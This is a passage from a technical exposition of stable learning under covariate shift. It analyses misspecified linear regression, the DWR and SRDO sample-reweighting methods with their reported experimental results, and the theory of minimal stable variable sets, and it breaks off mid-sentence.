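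A small example shows the direct effect. Let $S$ be 0 with probability 1/2, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. Let $V$ be +1 or −1, and let it match "S is nonzero" 90% of the time, so that $V$ is usually +1 when $S$ is nonzero and −1 when $S$ is zero. The outcome is $Y=S+S^2$, with no noise. A linear regression has no $S^2$ term, but $V$ is a good substitute for one, since $\mathbb{E}[V S^2]=0.5\times(0.9-0.1)=0.4$. The fitted model is

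$$\hat Y=0.5+S+0.4V.$$

Its error depends only on whether $V$ matches. The table compares the training data with an environment in which the match falls to 10%.

| $S$ | $V$ | Share in training | Share after the shift | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | +1 | 45% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Nonzero | −1 | 5% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Zero | +1 | 5% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Zero | −1 | 45% | 5% | 0.01 |

With $V$ included, the regression has a mean squared error of 0.09 in training and 0.73 after the shift. Without $V$, the regression is $0.5+S$, and its error is 0.25 in both environments. The rule that produces $Y$ is the same in both, so this is pure covariate shift, and a model with an $S^2$ term would have made no errors.

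Weights that made $V$ independent of $S$ would also give $0.5+S$, without the analyst needing to know which feature was unstable. Decorrelation alone might not give this result, because $S$ and $V$ already have zero covariance here.

### When the omitted term does no harm

A misspecified model with correlated features does not always go wrong. Solving the two equations together gives

$$\hat\beta_V=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde V\,g(S)]}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde V^2]},$$

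where $\tilde V$ is what remains of $V$ after subtracting its best linear prediction from $S$. Only this remainder matters. If the features jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the remainder is independent of $S$, and the coefficient is zero. With $g(S)=S^3$, for instance, $V$ may be strongly correlated with the omitted term, but the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly.

Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, prove the general result that when features are jointly Gaussian, any feature with a nonzero coefficient in the best linear approximation also matters in the true nonlinear relation. A linear regression can therefore mislead about which features matter only if the dependence between $S$ and $V$ is more complicated than a Gaussian one. Such dependence can easily occur with yes-or-no features or in data selected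 in a biased way.

Kuang and colleagues simulated data with biased selection. They generated Gaussian features, half of them stable, and added the product of three stable features to a linear outcome. They were then more likely to keep an example when one unstable feature was close to the expected outcome. The correct coefficients for the unstable features are all zero, but the absolute values of the least squares estimates summed to 0.331 with 1,000 examples, 0.332 with 2,000 and 0.338 with 4,000, so more data did not bring the total closer to zero.

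### How much a small misspecification can matter

The omitted-term formula gives the error for a known $g$. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen and colleagues ask how bad the error can get when all that is known about the misspecification $b(x)$ is that its size never exceeds $\delta$. Their analysis does not divide the features into stable and unstable ones. Let $\bar\beta$ be the coefficients of the true linear part, and let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the smallest variance that any weighted sum of the features can have when the squares of its weights add up to 1. For features whose values have length at most 1, their Proposition 1 bounds the error with unlimited data:

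$$\|\hat\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le 2\,\frac{\delta}{\gamma}+\delta.$$

Least squares treats $b(x)$ as part of the outcome, so the errors in the slopes, $\Delta$, are the coefficients from a regression of $b(x)$ on the features. The fitted values of a regression cannot vary more than the quantity it fits, so the variance of $x\cdot\Delta$ is at most $\delta^2$. This variance is also at least $\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2$, by the definition of the smallest eigenvalue, so $\|\Delta\|\le\delta/\gamma$. The intercept can be wrong by a further $\delta+\delta/\gamma$.

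Two nearly identical features make $\gamma$ small. For example, $\gamma=0.1$ for two normal features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99. If $b(x)$ is $\delta$ when $x_1>x_2$ and $-\delta$ otherwise, the best linear fit to $b$ adds about $5.6\delta$ to the coefficient of $x_1$ and subtracts the same amount from that of $x_2$. This is harmless in training because $x_1-x_2$ is typically about 0.14, so the two errors nearly cancel and change the prediction by about $0.8\delta$. In an environment where the features are uncorrelated, $x_1-x_2$ is typically ten times as large, so the errors change the prediction by about $8\delta$.

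Collinearity, a strong linear relation between features, makes coefficients imprecise, but more data fixes this if the model is correct. The error from a misspecified model remains even with infinite data. In one of Shen and colleagues' simulations, with ten features in pairs correlated at 0.9, the total error of the least-squares coefficients fell only from 3.24 to 3.17 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000. They placed the misspecification along the direction of the smallest eigenvalue, which is the worst case, and made it a linear function of the features, so least squares could absorb it completely into the coefficients. The simulation shows how large the coefficient error can be, but not how often nonlinearity in real data would cause such an error.

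Reweighting to bring $\gamma$ close to 1 reduces the error to the order of $\delta$, but not to zero, and somewhat increases the variance. In the three-valued example, $\delta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is about 0.71, so the bound on the slopes is 0.71, and the actual error is 0.4. That example has no collinearity, and the whole error comes from $V$ standing in for $S^2$.

### Why Lasso and ridge do not cure the problem

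Analysts usually deal with correlated features by penalising large coefficients. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some to zero, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. Neither penalty depends on whether a feature's relation to the outcome is stable. Analysts also choose the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on held-out training data, where an unstable feature is useful.

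In the three-valued example, with both features scaled to variance 1, ridge shrinks the two coefficients by the same factor, so $V$ keeps its relative influence. Lasso can remove $V$, but the penalty needed to do so also shrinks the coefficient on $S$ from 1 to 0.43. The resulting error is 0.41 in both environments, compared with 0.25 for a regression that omits $V$.

Ridge regression can introduce a spurious coefficient that least squares would not. If $Y=S$ exactly, and $S$ and $V$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, least squares gives $V$ a coefficient of zero. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients changes the fit to $0.725S+0.225V$, because splitting a coefficient between two similar features lowers the penalty while barely changing the predictions.

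Bombari and Mondelli prove that when the stable features are uncorrelated with each other and there are enough data for the number of features, the ridge penalty that minimizes error on data like the training data lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on spurious features. They also show that a very wide network with random, fixed inner weights behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when it is trained without one.

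The table gives results from Kuang and colleagues' simulation with 2,000 examples and ten features. The last column is for their own regression with decorrelating weights.

| Measure | Least squares | Lasso | Ridge | Decorrelating weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of coefficients on $V$ | 0.332 | 0.334 | 0.335 | 0.077 |
| Average_Error | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| Stability_Error | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.103 | 0.012 |

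Kuang and colleagues explain that Lasso makes the omission worse by dropping further features. The comparison slightly disadvantages both penalties, because the experimenters did not allow a penalty of zero, which would have reproduced least squares. Penalties can still help for other reasons. Shen and colleagues trained models on the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on newer houses. Lasso and a combination of the two penalties clearly beat least squares, and they attribute this to lower variance.

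### Accuracy near the training data or far from it

Removing the influence of $V$ discards a useful predictor wherever the training correlation persists. In the three-valued example, the regression with $V$ is better than the one without it when $V$ matches more than 70% of the time, and worse when $V$ matches less often.

The simulation by Kuang and colleagues has a similar crossover. Their weighted regression did worse than the other methods in test environments where the unstable feature was clearly correlated with the outcome in the same direction as in training, and much better where the correlation was clearly reversed. Its lower Average_Error is partly due to the choice of test environments, since the correlation was reversed in half of their range.

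Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on air pollution. Their models predicted the concentration of coarse particles from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, and were trained on data from one US state and tested on ten. The weighted regression did worse in states whose average weather was similar to the training state's and better in the states where it differed most. They attribute the loss in similar states to the extra variance from reweighting. They tuned the models on data from four of the ten states, which made the test easier than if training and tuning had used a single source of data.

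An unstable feature may also carry information about an unrecorded cause. The omitted-term analysis excludes this case by assuming that all stable features are observed. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) study an outcome $Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon$, where $C_1$ is unrecorded but a feature $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$ is available. $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon$ and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. Using $X$ as well as $C_2$ lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. If $X$ later becomes noisier, a model trained on both features in the original data does worse than one using only $C_2$ once the added noise has a variance above 2. Zuo and Wang conclude that no fixed set of features is best for every shift.

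Researchers don't yet know how often real shifts are large enough to justify the sacrifice. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, in both the training domain and new domains. They dropped features instead of reweighting examples, and their causal sets were small (5 of 46 features for hospital readmission, for example), so some of the loss in accuracy came from discarding stable information.

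Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the non-causal features in these tasks had nearly the same relation to the outcome in every domain, while several of the supposedly causal ones did not. In their simulation, the model with all the features performed better than the causal model when the non-causal relations stayed the same, but worse when those relations changed sign.

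## Learning decorrelating weights for regression

Making the features independent removes an unstable feature's coefficient from a misspecified regression, but it requires finding suitable sample weights. Two methods for learning these weights appeared at the same conference in 2020, and later papers treat both as standard. Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), which supplied the weights in the last section's comparisons, adjusts them until the covariances between features are small. The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO) estimates a density ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the real data from an artificial copy with independent features.

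### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

Kuang and colleagues start from the condition on all powers of two features. For features $j$ and $k$, the ideal weights would minimise

$$\sum_{a=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty}\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[X_j^aX_k^b]-\mathbb{E}_w[X_j^a]\,\mathbb{E}_w[X_k^b]\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the weighted data. No finite dataset can be expected to satisfy infinitely many conditions, so DWR keeps only $a=b=1$. Its loss is the sum of the squared weighted covariances:

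$$\mathcal{L}_B(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{k\ne j}\left(\frac1n\sum_i w_ix_{ij}x_{ik}-\frac1n\sum_i w_ix_{ij}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i w_ix_{ik}\right)^2.$$

Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features, there are non-negative weights that make this loss go to zero as the sample grows. They construct these weights from the density ratio for independence, replacing the true densities with smoothed estimates.

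Many other weights also decorrelate the features. Yu and colleagues consider a stricter version of DWR in which every feature must also have a weighted mean of zero. This version imposes $p(p-1)/2$ conditions on covariances, $p$ on means and one on the sum of the weights, for a total of $p(p+1)/2+1$ linear equations in the $n$ weights. If a solution exists and there are more examples than equations, there are infinitely many solutions. Ten features give 56 equations, so 57 examples are enough to meet the second condition.

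To pick one solution, DWR adds two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_B(w)+\frac{\lambda_3}{n}\sum_i w_i^2+\lambda_4\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i-1\Big)^2.$$

The $\lambda_3$ term pulls the weights towards equality, which usually leaves some correlation in place. The $\lambda_4$ term keeps their average near 1, so that they cannot all shrink to zero. For bounded features, Kuang and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique if $p^2$ is much larger than both $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$, and $\lambda_3$ times the sample size is much larger than $p^2+\lambda_4$. With 2,000 examples and ten features, $\lambda_3$ has to be far above 0.05 and far below 100, so setting both penalties to 1 meets these conditions.

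The full algorithm learns the weights and the regression coefficients together. It minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i w_i(y_i-x_i\cdot\beta)^2$ while limiting the decorrelation loss, the two penalties and the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Every weight starts at 1 and every coefficient at 0. Each iteration updates the weights by gradient descent with the coefficients fixed, then the coefficients with the weights fixed, until the objective converges. An iteration takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, because there are about $p^2$ covariances and each is a sum over $n$ examples. Going from 10 features to 40 therefore takes about 16 times as many operations.

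Joint training lets the outcomes influence the weights, as in CRLR. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their own implementation of DWR by learning the weights from the features alone and then fitting a weighted regression.

### The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator

SRDO never computes a covariance. The algorithm by Shen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Build an artificial table of the same size as the data, filling each column with values drawn at random from the same column of the real table. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the values in a row now come from unrelated examples, so the features are independent.
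2. Label the artificial rows $Z=1$ and the real rows $Z=0$, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Give each real row the weight $P(Z=1\mid x)/P(Z=0\mid x)$, using the classifier's probabilities.
4. Divide the weights by their mean, so that they average 1.

Bayes' theorem explains why this works. With equally many rows of each kind,

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)}=\frac{P^{\text{tr}}(x_1)\cdots P^{\text{tr}}(x_p)}{P^{\text{tr}}(x_1,\dots,x_p)},$$

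which is the density ratio for independence. A real row that looks artificial has a combination of features that is rarer in the data than it would be under independence, so it gets a large weight.

Each column has the same distribution in both tables, so the tables differ only in how the columns depend on each other. A plain logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so as the classifier it would do no better than guessing and would return equal weights. Xu and colleagues use a neural network with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units. They clip the sample weights to the range from $1/\gamma$ to $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 5, 10 or 20 (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the eigenvalue in the last section).

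Shen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, some set of weights brings every covariance between features below any chosen $\xi>0$, provided that the ratio between a uniform density and the density of the features stays within fixed bounds. If each of the $p$ features has a weighted variance of 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is then at least $1-(p-1)\xi$. For ten features with no correlation above 0.05, this lower bound is 0.55, whereas the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1 for features in pairs correlated at 0.9. The proof reweights the data to a uniform distribution, while the algorithm keeps each feature's own distribution, but the features are independent in both target distributions.

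The result is a pretreatment of the data, which an analyst can combine with least squares, Lasso or another standard method. Logistic regression needs an adjustment because its loss is not a squared error. Near a preliminary solution that predicts the probability $\tilde p(x)$, the loss behaves like a least-squares problem in which each example already has the weight $\tilde p(x)(1-\tilde p(x))$. To make the features uncorrelated after this built-in weighting, Shen and colleagues divide by it:

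$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\tilde p(x)\,(1-\tilde p(x))}\cdot\frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)}.$$

The extra factor is 4 at a predicted probability of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so a few examples with confident predictions could dominate the fit. Shen and colleagues suggest ignoring examples that the preliminary model already predicts accurately and with high confidence, which makes the weights less variable.

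### Both methods on the three-valued example

In the last section's example, $S$ is 0 half the time and otherwise +1 or −1, $V$ correctly indicates whether $S$ is nonzero 90% of the time, and $Y=S+S^2$. Least squares gives $0.5+S+0.4V$. The table shows each method's results on 1,000 rows in exactly these proportions, assuming an ideal classifier for SRDO and weights learned from the features alone for DWR.

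| $S$ | $V$ | Real rows | Artificial rows | $P(Z=1\mid x)$ | SRDO weight | DWR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | +1 | 450 | 250 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Nonzero | −1 | 50 | 250 | 0.83 | 5 | 1 |
| Zero | +1 | 50 | 250 | 0.83 | 5 | 1 |
| Zero | −1 | 450 | 250 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1 |

$S$ and $V$ already have zero covariance, so DWR's loss is zero with equal weights, and the penalty on uneven weights keeps them equal. The coefficient on $V$ therefore stays at 0.4. Joint training would do slightly worse. The regression predicts badly on rows where $V$ does not match $S^2$, so the algorithm can lower its objective by giving those rows less weight. The covariance stays at zero, but the link between $V$ and $S^2$ becomes stronger, which raises the coefficient on $V$ above 0.4.

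With SRDO's weights, each of the four rows of the table makes up a quarter of the weighted data. $V$ no longer carries information about $S^2$, so its coefficient is 0 and the fitted line is $0.5+S$. However, a tenth of the examples now have half of the total weight.

DWR can reach the same result by using higher moments. Kuang and colleagues say an analyst can add powers of the features to the decorrelation loss without adding them to the regression. Here the condition with $a=2$ and $b=1$ fails, since $\mathbb{E}[S^2V]=0.4$ while $\mathbb{E}[S^2]\,\mathbb{E}[V]=0$. Once the loss includes the covariance between $S^2$ and $V$, equal weights no longer minimise it. Because $S$ has only three values and $V$ only two, any weights that make $V$ uncorrelated with both $S$ and $S^2$ also make it independent of $S$. The coefficient on $V$ is then zero.

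Even with the spread penalty, these weights can give a poor fit. The least uneven ones put about 80% of the total weight on a single combination, such as nonzero $S$ with $V=+1$. They remove $V$ from the fitted line, but the line becomes roughly $0.9+S$, with a mean squared error of 0.41 instead of 0.25. Requiring the averages of $S$, $S^2$ and $V$ to stay at their training values prevents this and gives exactly SRDO's weights.

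Adding the square of every feature doubles the number of columns and roughly quadruples the number of covariances. Even with all powers included, DWR would make the features independent only in pairs, so it could miss an unstable feature that depends on a combination of two others. SRDO aims for joint independence, and its classifier would detect such a feature if it were flexible enough. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, SRDO outperformed DWR in most settings, especially when the outcome had a complex nonlinear relation to the features. DWR performed well when the omitted term was a product of three features.

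### DWR on simulated data and air pollution

Kuang and colleagues controlled the strength of selection bias in their simulation with a bias rate $r$. For $r>1$, they kept each example with probability $r^{-5D}$, where $D$ is the distance between an unstable feature and the expected outcome. At $r=1.7$, an example with a distance of 1 had a 7% chance of being kept. Negative rates reversed the sign of the correlation, and the test environments used rates from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Because selection depended only on the features, the environments differed by covariate shift.

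In the last section's table, which covers 2,000 examples, ten features and a training bias of 1.7, DWR had the lowest Average_Error and Stability_Error. It also estimated the stable coefficients better than least squares did, with a total error of 0.581 against 0.887. DWR's advantage over least squares grew as the training bias rose from 1.5 to 2.0, because the Average_Error of least squares increased from 0.486 to 0.568 while DWR's stayed at 0.476. The weights also weakened the correlation between the unstable feature and the omitted product, although the loss does not target that correlation directly. Linear decorrelation was therefore a useful approximation to independence in this simulation.

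More features made the task harder. These results are for 2,000 examples and a bias rate of 1.5:

| Features | Error on $V$, least squares | Error on $V$, DWR | Stability_Error, least squares | Stability_Error, DWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.138 | 0.073 |

DWR removed 79% of the coefficient error on the unstable features with ten features in total, but only 8% with forty. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* explains that the decorrelation loss is hard to bring near zero unless the sample is much larger than the number of features, and forty features have 780 covariances. DWR still cut Stability_Error by almost half with forty features. Selection acted on only four of the twenty unstable features, so perhaps DWR reduced the coefficients that selection had distorted while adding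 noise to the rest.

In the last section's air-quality test, DWR's gains in the states most different from the training state outweighed its losses in the most similar ones, and it had the best Average_Error and Stability_Error over all ten states. Kuang and colleagues measured how different two states were by summing the differences in their average temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. This measure ignores correlations between features, but DWR is meant to guard against changes in those correlations. The test therefore shows that DWR did better in states with different weather, but not that changed correlations were the reason.

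### SRDO on simulated data, house prices and advertisements

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO with ten features in correlated pairs. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.9.

| Examples | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO | Average_Error, least squares | Average_Error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 | 1.385 |
| 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 | 1.384 |
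| 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 | 1.269 |

With 500 examples, SRDO estimated the coefficients worse than least squares did. Shen and colleagues attributed this to the extra variance from reweighting. With larger samples, SRDO was clearly better. Its advantage also grew with the correlation. At 1,000 examples, it lowered Average_Error by 0.03 when the correlation was 0.5 and by 0.25 when it was 0.9.

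These figures are hard to interpret because the misspecification in this simulation was linear, as noted in the last section. For an exactly linear rule, weighted and unweighted least squares converge to the same coefficients, whatever the weights. In theory, then, reweighting should not help in the simulation as Shen and colleagues describe it, so the improvement at 10,000 examples must have some other cause. The prediction errors also come from each method's most accurate estimate during training, which makes every method look more accurate than it is.

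The real datasets don't have this problem. One contains houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015, with 16 features such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. Shen and colleagues divided the houses into six periods by year of construction, trained on those built from 1900 to 1919 and tested on all six. SRDO with ordinary least squares had the lowest average error, and its error varied less between periods than that of the other methods. Its error was similar to theirs on houses from the first two periods and much lower on those from the last four. Lasso also beat least squares on these data by reducing variance, but SRDO did better still without any penalty on the coefficients.

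The other dataset was the WeChat advertising data, this time with 56 features per user. Shen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on users in their twenties and tested it on five age groups. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "like" above a randomly chosen "dislike". SRDO generally helped in the age groups that differed most from the training group, but the overall improvement was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest that these features were less strongly correlated than the house features, which left less error to remove.

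### A later comparison

Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods again in a simulation with the same kind of selection and the same omitted product as DWR's. The stable features had pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the training bias was 2.1.

| Measure | Examples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average_Error | 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.405 |
| Average_Error | 2,000 | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.410 |
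| Average_Error | 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.428 |
| Stability_Error | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| Stability_Error | 2,000 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Stability_Error | 15,000 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

Both methods made the errors more even across environments, but neither had a lower average error than least squares at any sample size. With 1,000 examples, DWR's error in its worst environment was 0.701, against 0.502 for least squares, even though its errors varied less. Yu and colleagues attribute this to global decorrelation, which uses much of the data to remove harmless correlations among the stable features.

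SRDO did better when both groups of features had internal correlations of 0.7. With 1,000 examples, it lowered Average_Error from 0.532 to 0.460 and Stability_Error from 0.158 to 0.072. DWR's Average_Error in that setting was 0.519. When the training bias increased to 2.5, it rose to 0.861, compared with 0.602 for least squares and 0.488 for SRDO. DWR's original results therefore do not hold for every pattern of correlation, even within the same type of simulation.

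### Tuning without test environments

Both methods have settings to choose. DWR has four, and Kuang and colleagues tried five values for each, which makes 625 combinations. The usual way to choose is cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the training data, fitting the model to the rest, and keeping the settings that give the lowest error on the held-out part. But the held-out part contains the same spurious correlations. In the three-valued example, the regression that uses $V$ has an error of 0.09 on such data, while the one with SRDO's weights has 0.25, so cross-validation would wrongly choose the first.

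Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, found a similar conflict in random forests. They consider global decorrelation statistically difficult and often computationally infeasible when many features are correlated, so their method decorrelates one feature at a time. Its main setting is a minimum effective sample size, which limits how uneven the weights can be. A high minimum improved predictions on ordinary test data but made it harder to separate the features that affect the outcome from those that do not. Tuning for prediction alone would therefore lead an analyst to choose too little decorrelation for identifying the relevant features.

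Tuning on the test environments avoids the conflict but defeats the purpose of the method, which is meant for unseen environments. Other research on distribution shift has had the same difficulty. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) attributes existing algorithms' reported gains over ordinary training to penalties tuned on test environments, and instead sets aside 20% of the training data for tuning. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the gains on Colored MNIST vanished when researchers could not use the test environment to choose settings. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colours are misleading clues to the label.

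The clinical paper also considers a compromise that uses a separate environment only for validation. In some of its experiments, the spurious correlation in that environment is intermediate in strength between those in the training and test environments. DWR's air-quality test is similar, but its four validation states included the training state, and all four were among the ten test states. An analyst with labelled data from four states could also train on all of them, or use an invariant-learning method that needs several environments.

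Shen and colleagues tuned SRDO more strictly in their tests on real data, cross-validating within the training group (the oldest houses or users in their twenties). Yu and colleagues also tuned on part of the training data, which may partly explain their less favourable results for DWR, although they did not test the effect of tuning separately.

SRDO has a practical advantage because an analyst can measure how well its classifier separates real rows from artificial ones on held-out data without using the outcome. The classifier can therefore be tuned without rewarding spurious features. It also assigns weights to new examples, whereas DWR learns a separate number for each training example, so an analyst can use SRDO to compare models on reweighted validation data. In the three-valued example, on data reweighted with the exact density ratio, the regression that uses $V$ has an error of 0.41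 and the regression without $V$ has an error of 0.25, so the comparison would correctly favor the regression without $V$. The quality of the comparison depends on the quality of the weights, and every model has to be evaluated with the same weights, since a model evaluated on unweighted data would look better than it is. Held-out data also can't be used to determine how tightly to clip the weights, because that depends on how different the future environments will be.

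## When decorrelated regression selects the right features

An analyst can use a weighted regression as the final predictor, or use its coefficients only to choose features for a more flexible model. Xu and colleagues take the second approach in a paper first released as *Why Stable Learning Works?* (2021). They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect weights, the regression gives a coefficient of zero to every feature that the expected outcome does not depend on, even if the outcome depends on the other features nonlinearly. A feature that the expected outcome does depend on gets a nonzero coefficient under some weights, but not necessarily under the ones the analyst has learned.

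### The minimal stable variable set

A set of features $S$ is a stable variable set if it gives the same expected outcome as all the features together:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

The full set of features is always a stable variable set. A stable variable set is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a stable variable set. When the outcome is $f(S)$ plus noise that is independent of all the features, the minimal set consists of the features that $f$ depends on, however they are related to the other features. Xu and colleagues describe these features as the direct causes of the outcome in this case. But the definition is only about prediction, so the minimal stable variable set for a disease can include a symptom, because the symptom is informative even when the causes are known.

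Some datasets have more than one minimal set. For example, if a table lists the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either column is enough. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a strictly positive density, which means that any values the features take separately can also occur together. This extends the overlap condition to features of any kind.

Under this assumption, the minimal set is unique. Suppose two stable variable sets share the features $C$, and one also contains $A$ while the other also contains $B$. The expected outcome then has two expressions,

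$$f(c,a)=g(c,b)\quad\text{for all } a,\,b,\,c.$$

If $a$ varies while $b$ and $c$ stay fixed, the right side does not change, so $f$ cannot depend on $a$, and $C$ alone is a stable variable set. Two different minimal sets would therefore share a smaller stable variable set, so they could not be minimal. The argument fails for the two temperature columns because one reading cannot vary while the other stays fixed.

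Two thermometers with small independent errors do meet the condition. Their minimal set is unique in theory, but finding that set may take a lot of data, because only the rare readings on which the thermometers clearly disagree can show which one matters.

### Why the set suffices under covariate shift

Covariate shift leaves $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ unchanged, so if it equals $f(S)$ in the training data, it also does in every test environment that covers the same range of feature values. This expectation is also the prediction that minimises the mean squared error and, for a yes-or-no outcome, the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression uses. It follows that the smallest set of features that allows the best possible predictions in the test environment is the minimal stable variable set of the training data (Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3.1).

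The theorem assumes a learning algorithm that can approximate any expected outcome. Given unlimited data, such an algorithm would predict equally well from all the features, since the full set is also a stable variable set, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the smaller set. Xu and colleagues prefer it because the relations among features may change, and a model that doesn't use the unnecessary features cannot make errors because of them. This is the earlier argument about misspecification, and it matters only when the model is too simple or there is too little data to learn $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$.

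In the three-valued example, where $Y=S+S^2$ and $V$ tends to indicate whether $S$ is nonzero, the minimal stable variable set is $S$ alone. The weighted linear regression, $0.5+S$, gives $V$ a coefficient of zero but still has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the analyst uses the regression only to discard $V$ and then fits $Y$ as a curve in $S$, the error falls to zero in every environment.

### The Markov boundary and the choice of loss

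Research on causal discovery has a similar concept, the Markov boundary. It is the smallest set $M$ that makes the outcome independent of all the other features:

$$Y\perp (X\setminus M)\mid M.$$

In a causal diagram, it usually consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The Markov boundary preserves the whole distribution of the outcome, whereas the minimal stable variable set preserves only the mean. Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, give an example that separates the two:

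$$Y=f(X_1)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise}\sim N\big(0,\rho(X_2)^2\big).$$

Here $X_2$ affects only how widely the outcome varies around its mean. The Markov boundary contains both features, and the minimal stable variable set contains only $X_1$. Someone predicting a delivery time can ignore a feature like $X_2$ if they only want a small squared error, but needs it to estimate the chance that the delivery will be more than an hour late.

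Xu and colleagues prove that the minimal stable variable set always lies within the Markov boundary. In regression it can be smaller than the boundary, which they present as an advantage. They claim the same advantage for binary classification, but there the two sets are identical, because the expected value of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

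Xu and colleagues also argue that their set is easier to find than the Markov boundary. Algorithms for finding the Markov boundary usually test for conditional independence, and they cite a proof by Shah and Peters that such testing is inherently hard. Reweighting avoids these tests but requires estimating a density ratio over all the features, which is also hard.

Strobl and Visweswaran avoid both by fitting a modified ridge regression to the unweighted data. They prove that the features with nonzero coefficients belong to the Markov boundary, though some members may be missing. Their main assumption is that the features' expected values are linear functions of the combinations of features that determine the outcome. Jointly Gaussian features satisfy it, which is consistent with the earlier result that linear regression on such features is not misleading. The three-valued example, which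 is the kind of data reweighting is meant for, violates it because the average of $V$ is not a linear function of $S$.

The theory concerns means, so it covers only losses for which the best prediction is the mean. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, and a feature that makes the outcome more skewed can change the median without changing the mean. The theory also doesn't cover classification with more than two classes. If the labels 1, 2 and 3 stand for dog, cat and horse, their expected value is meaningless. Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work, so their results don't directly apply to most image-classification tasks.

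### Why unnecessary features get zero coefficients

Theorem 5.1 is the main result in favour of the method. Consider a weighted regression without an intercept, fitted to unlimited data, with weights that make the features independent and give each a mean of zero. The features are then uncorrelated, so the regression treats each one separately:

$$\beta_w(X_i)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY]}{\mathbb{E}_w[X_i^2]}.$$

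If $X_i$ is outside the minimal stable variable set, the expected outcome is some function $f(X_{-i})$ of the other features. The weights depend only on the features, so they leave this function unchanged, and

$$\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY]=\mathbb{E}_w[X_i\,f(X_{-i})]=\mathbb{E}_w[X_i]\;\mathbb{E}_w[f(X_{-i})]=0.$$

The coefficient is therefore zero for any $f$, provided the averages involved are finite. This holds for every valid set of weights, so it does not matter which one the algorithm finds.

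The step that splits the average in two requires $X_i$ to be independent of all the other features jointly. Zero covariance is enough if $f$ is linear, and pairwise independence is enough if $f$ is a sum of separate functions of each feature. An outcome that depends on combinations of features can require joint independence.

The features must have zero means because, in a regression without an intercept, irrelevant features may get nonzero coefficients that compensate for its absence. If the outcome is always 1 and two independent features each average 1, both get positive coefficients although neither affects the outcome. The appendix proof by Xu and colleagues uses variances and covariances, which is equivalent to including an intercept, so that version of the theorem holds for any means.

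### Stable features that the regression can miss

By Theorem 5.2, for each feature in the minimal stable variable set, some set of weights makes the input features independent and gives that feature a nonzero coefficient. Xu and colleagues note in Remark 5.1 that the method may fail "in very rare cases", when a feature is related to the outcome in the weighted data but has no linear correlation with it.

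The outcome $Y=X_1X_2$ is such a case. Both features belong to the minimal stable variable set, since neither is any use without the other. But if they are independent with mean zero,

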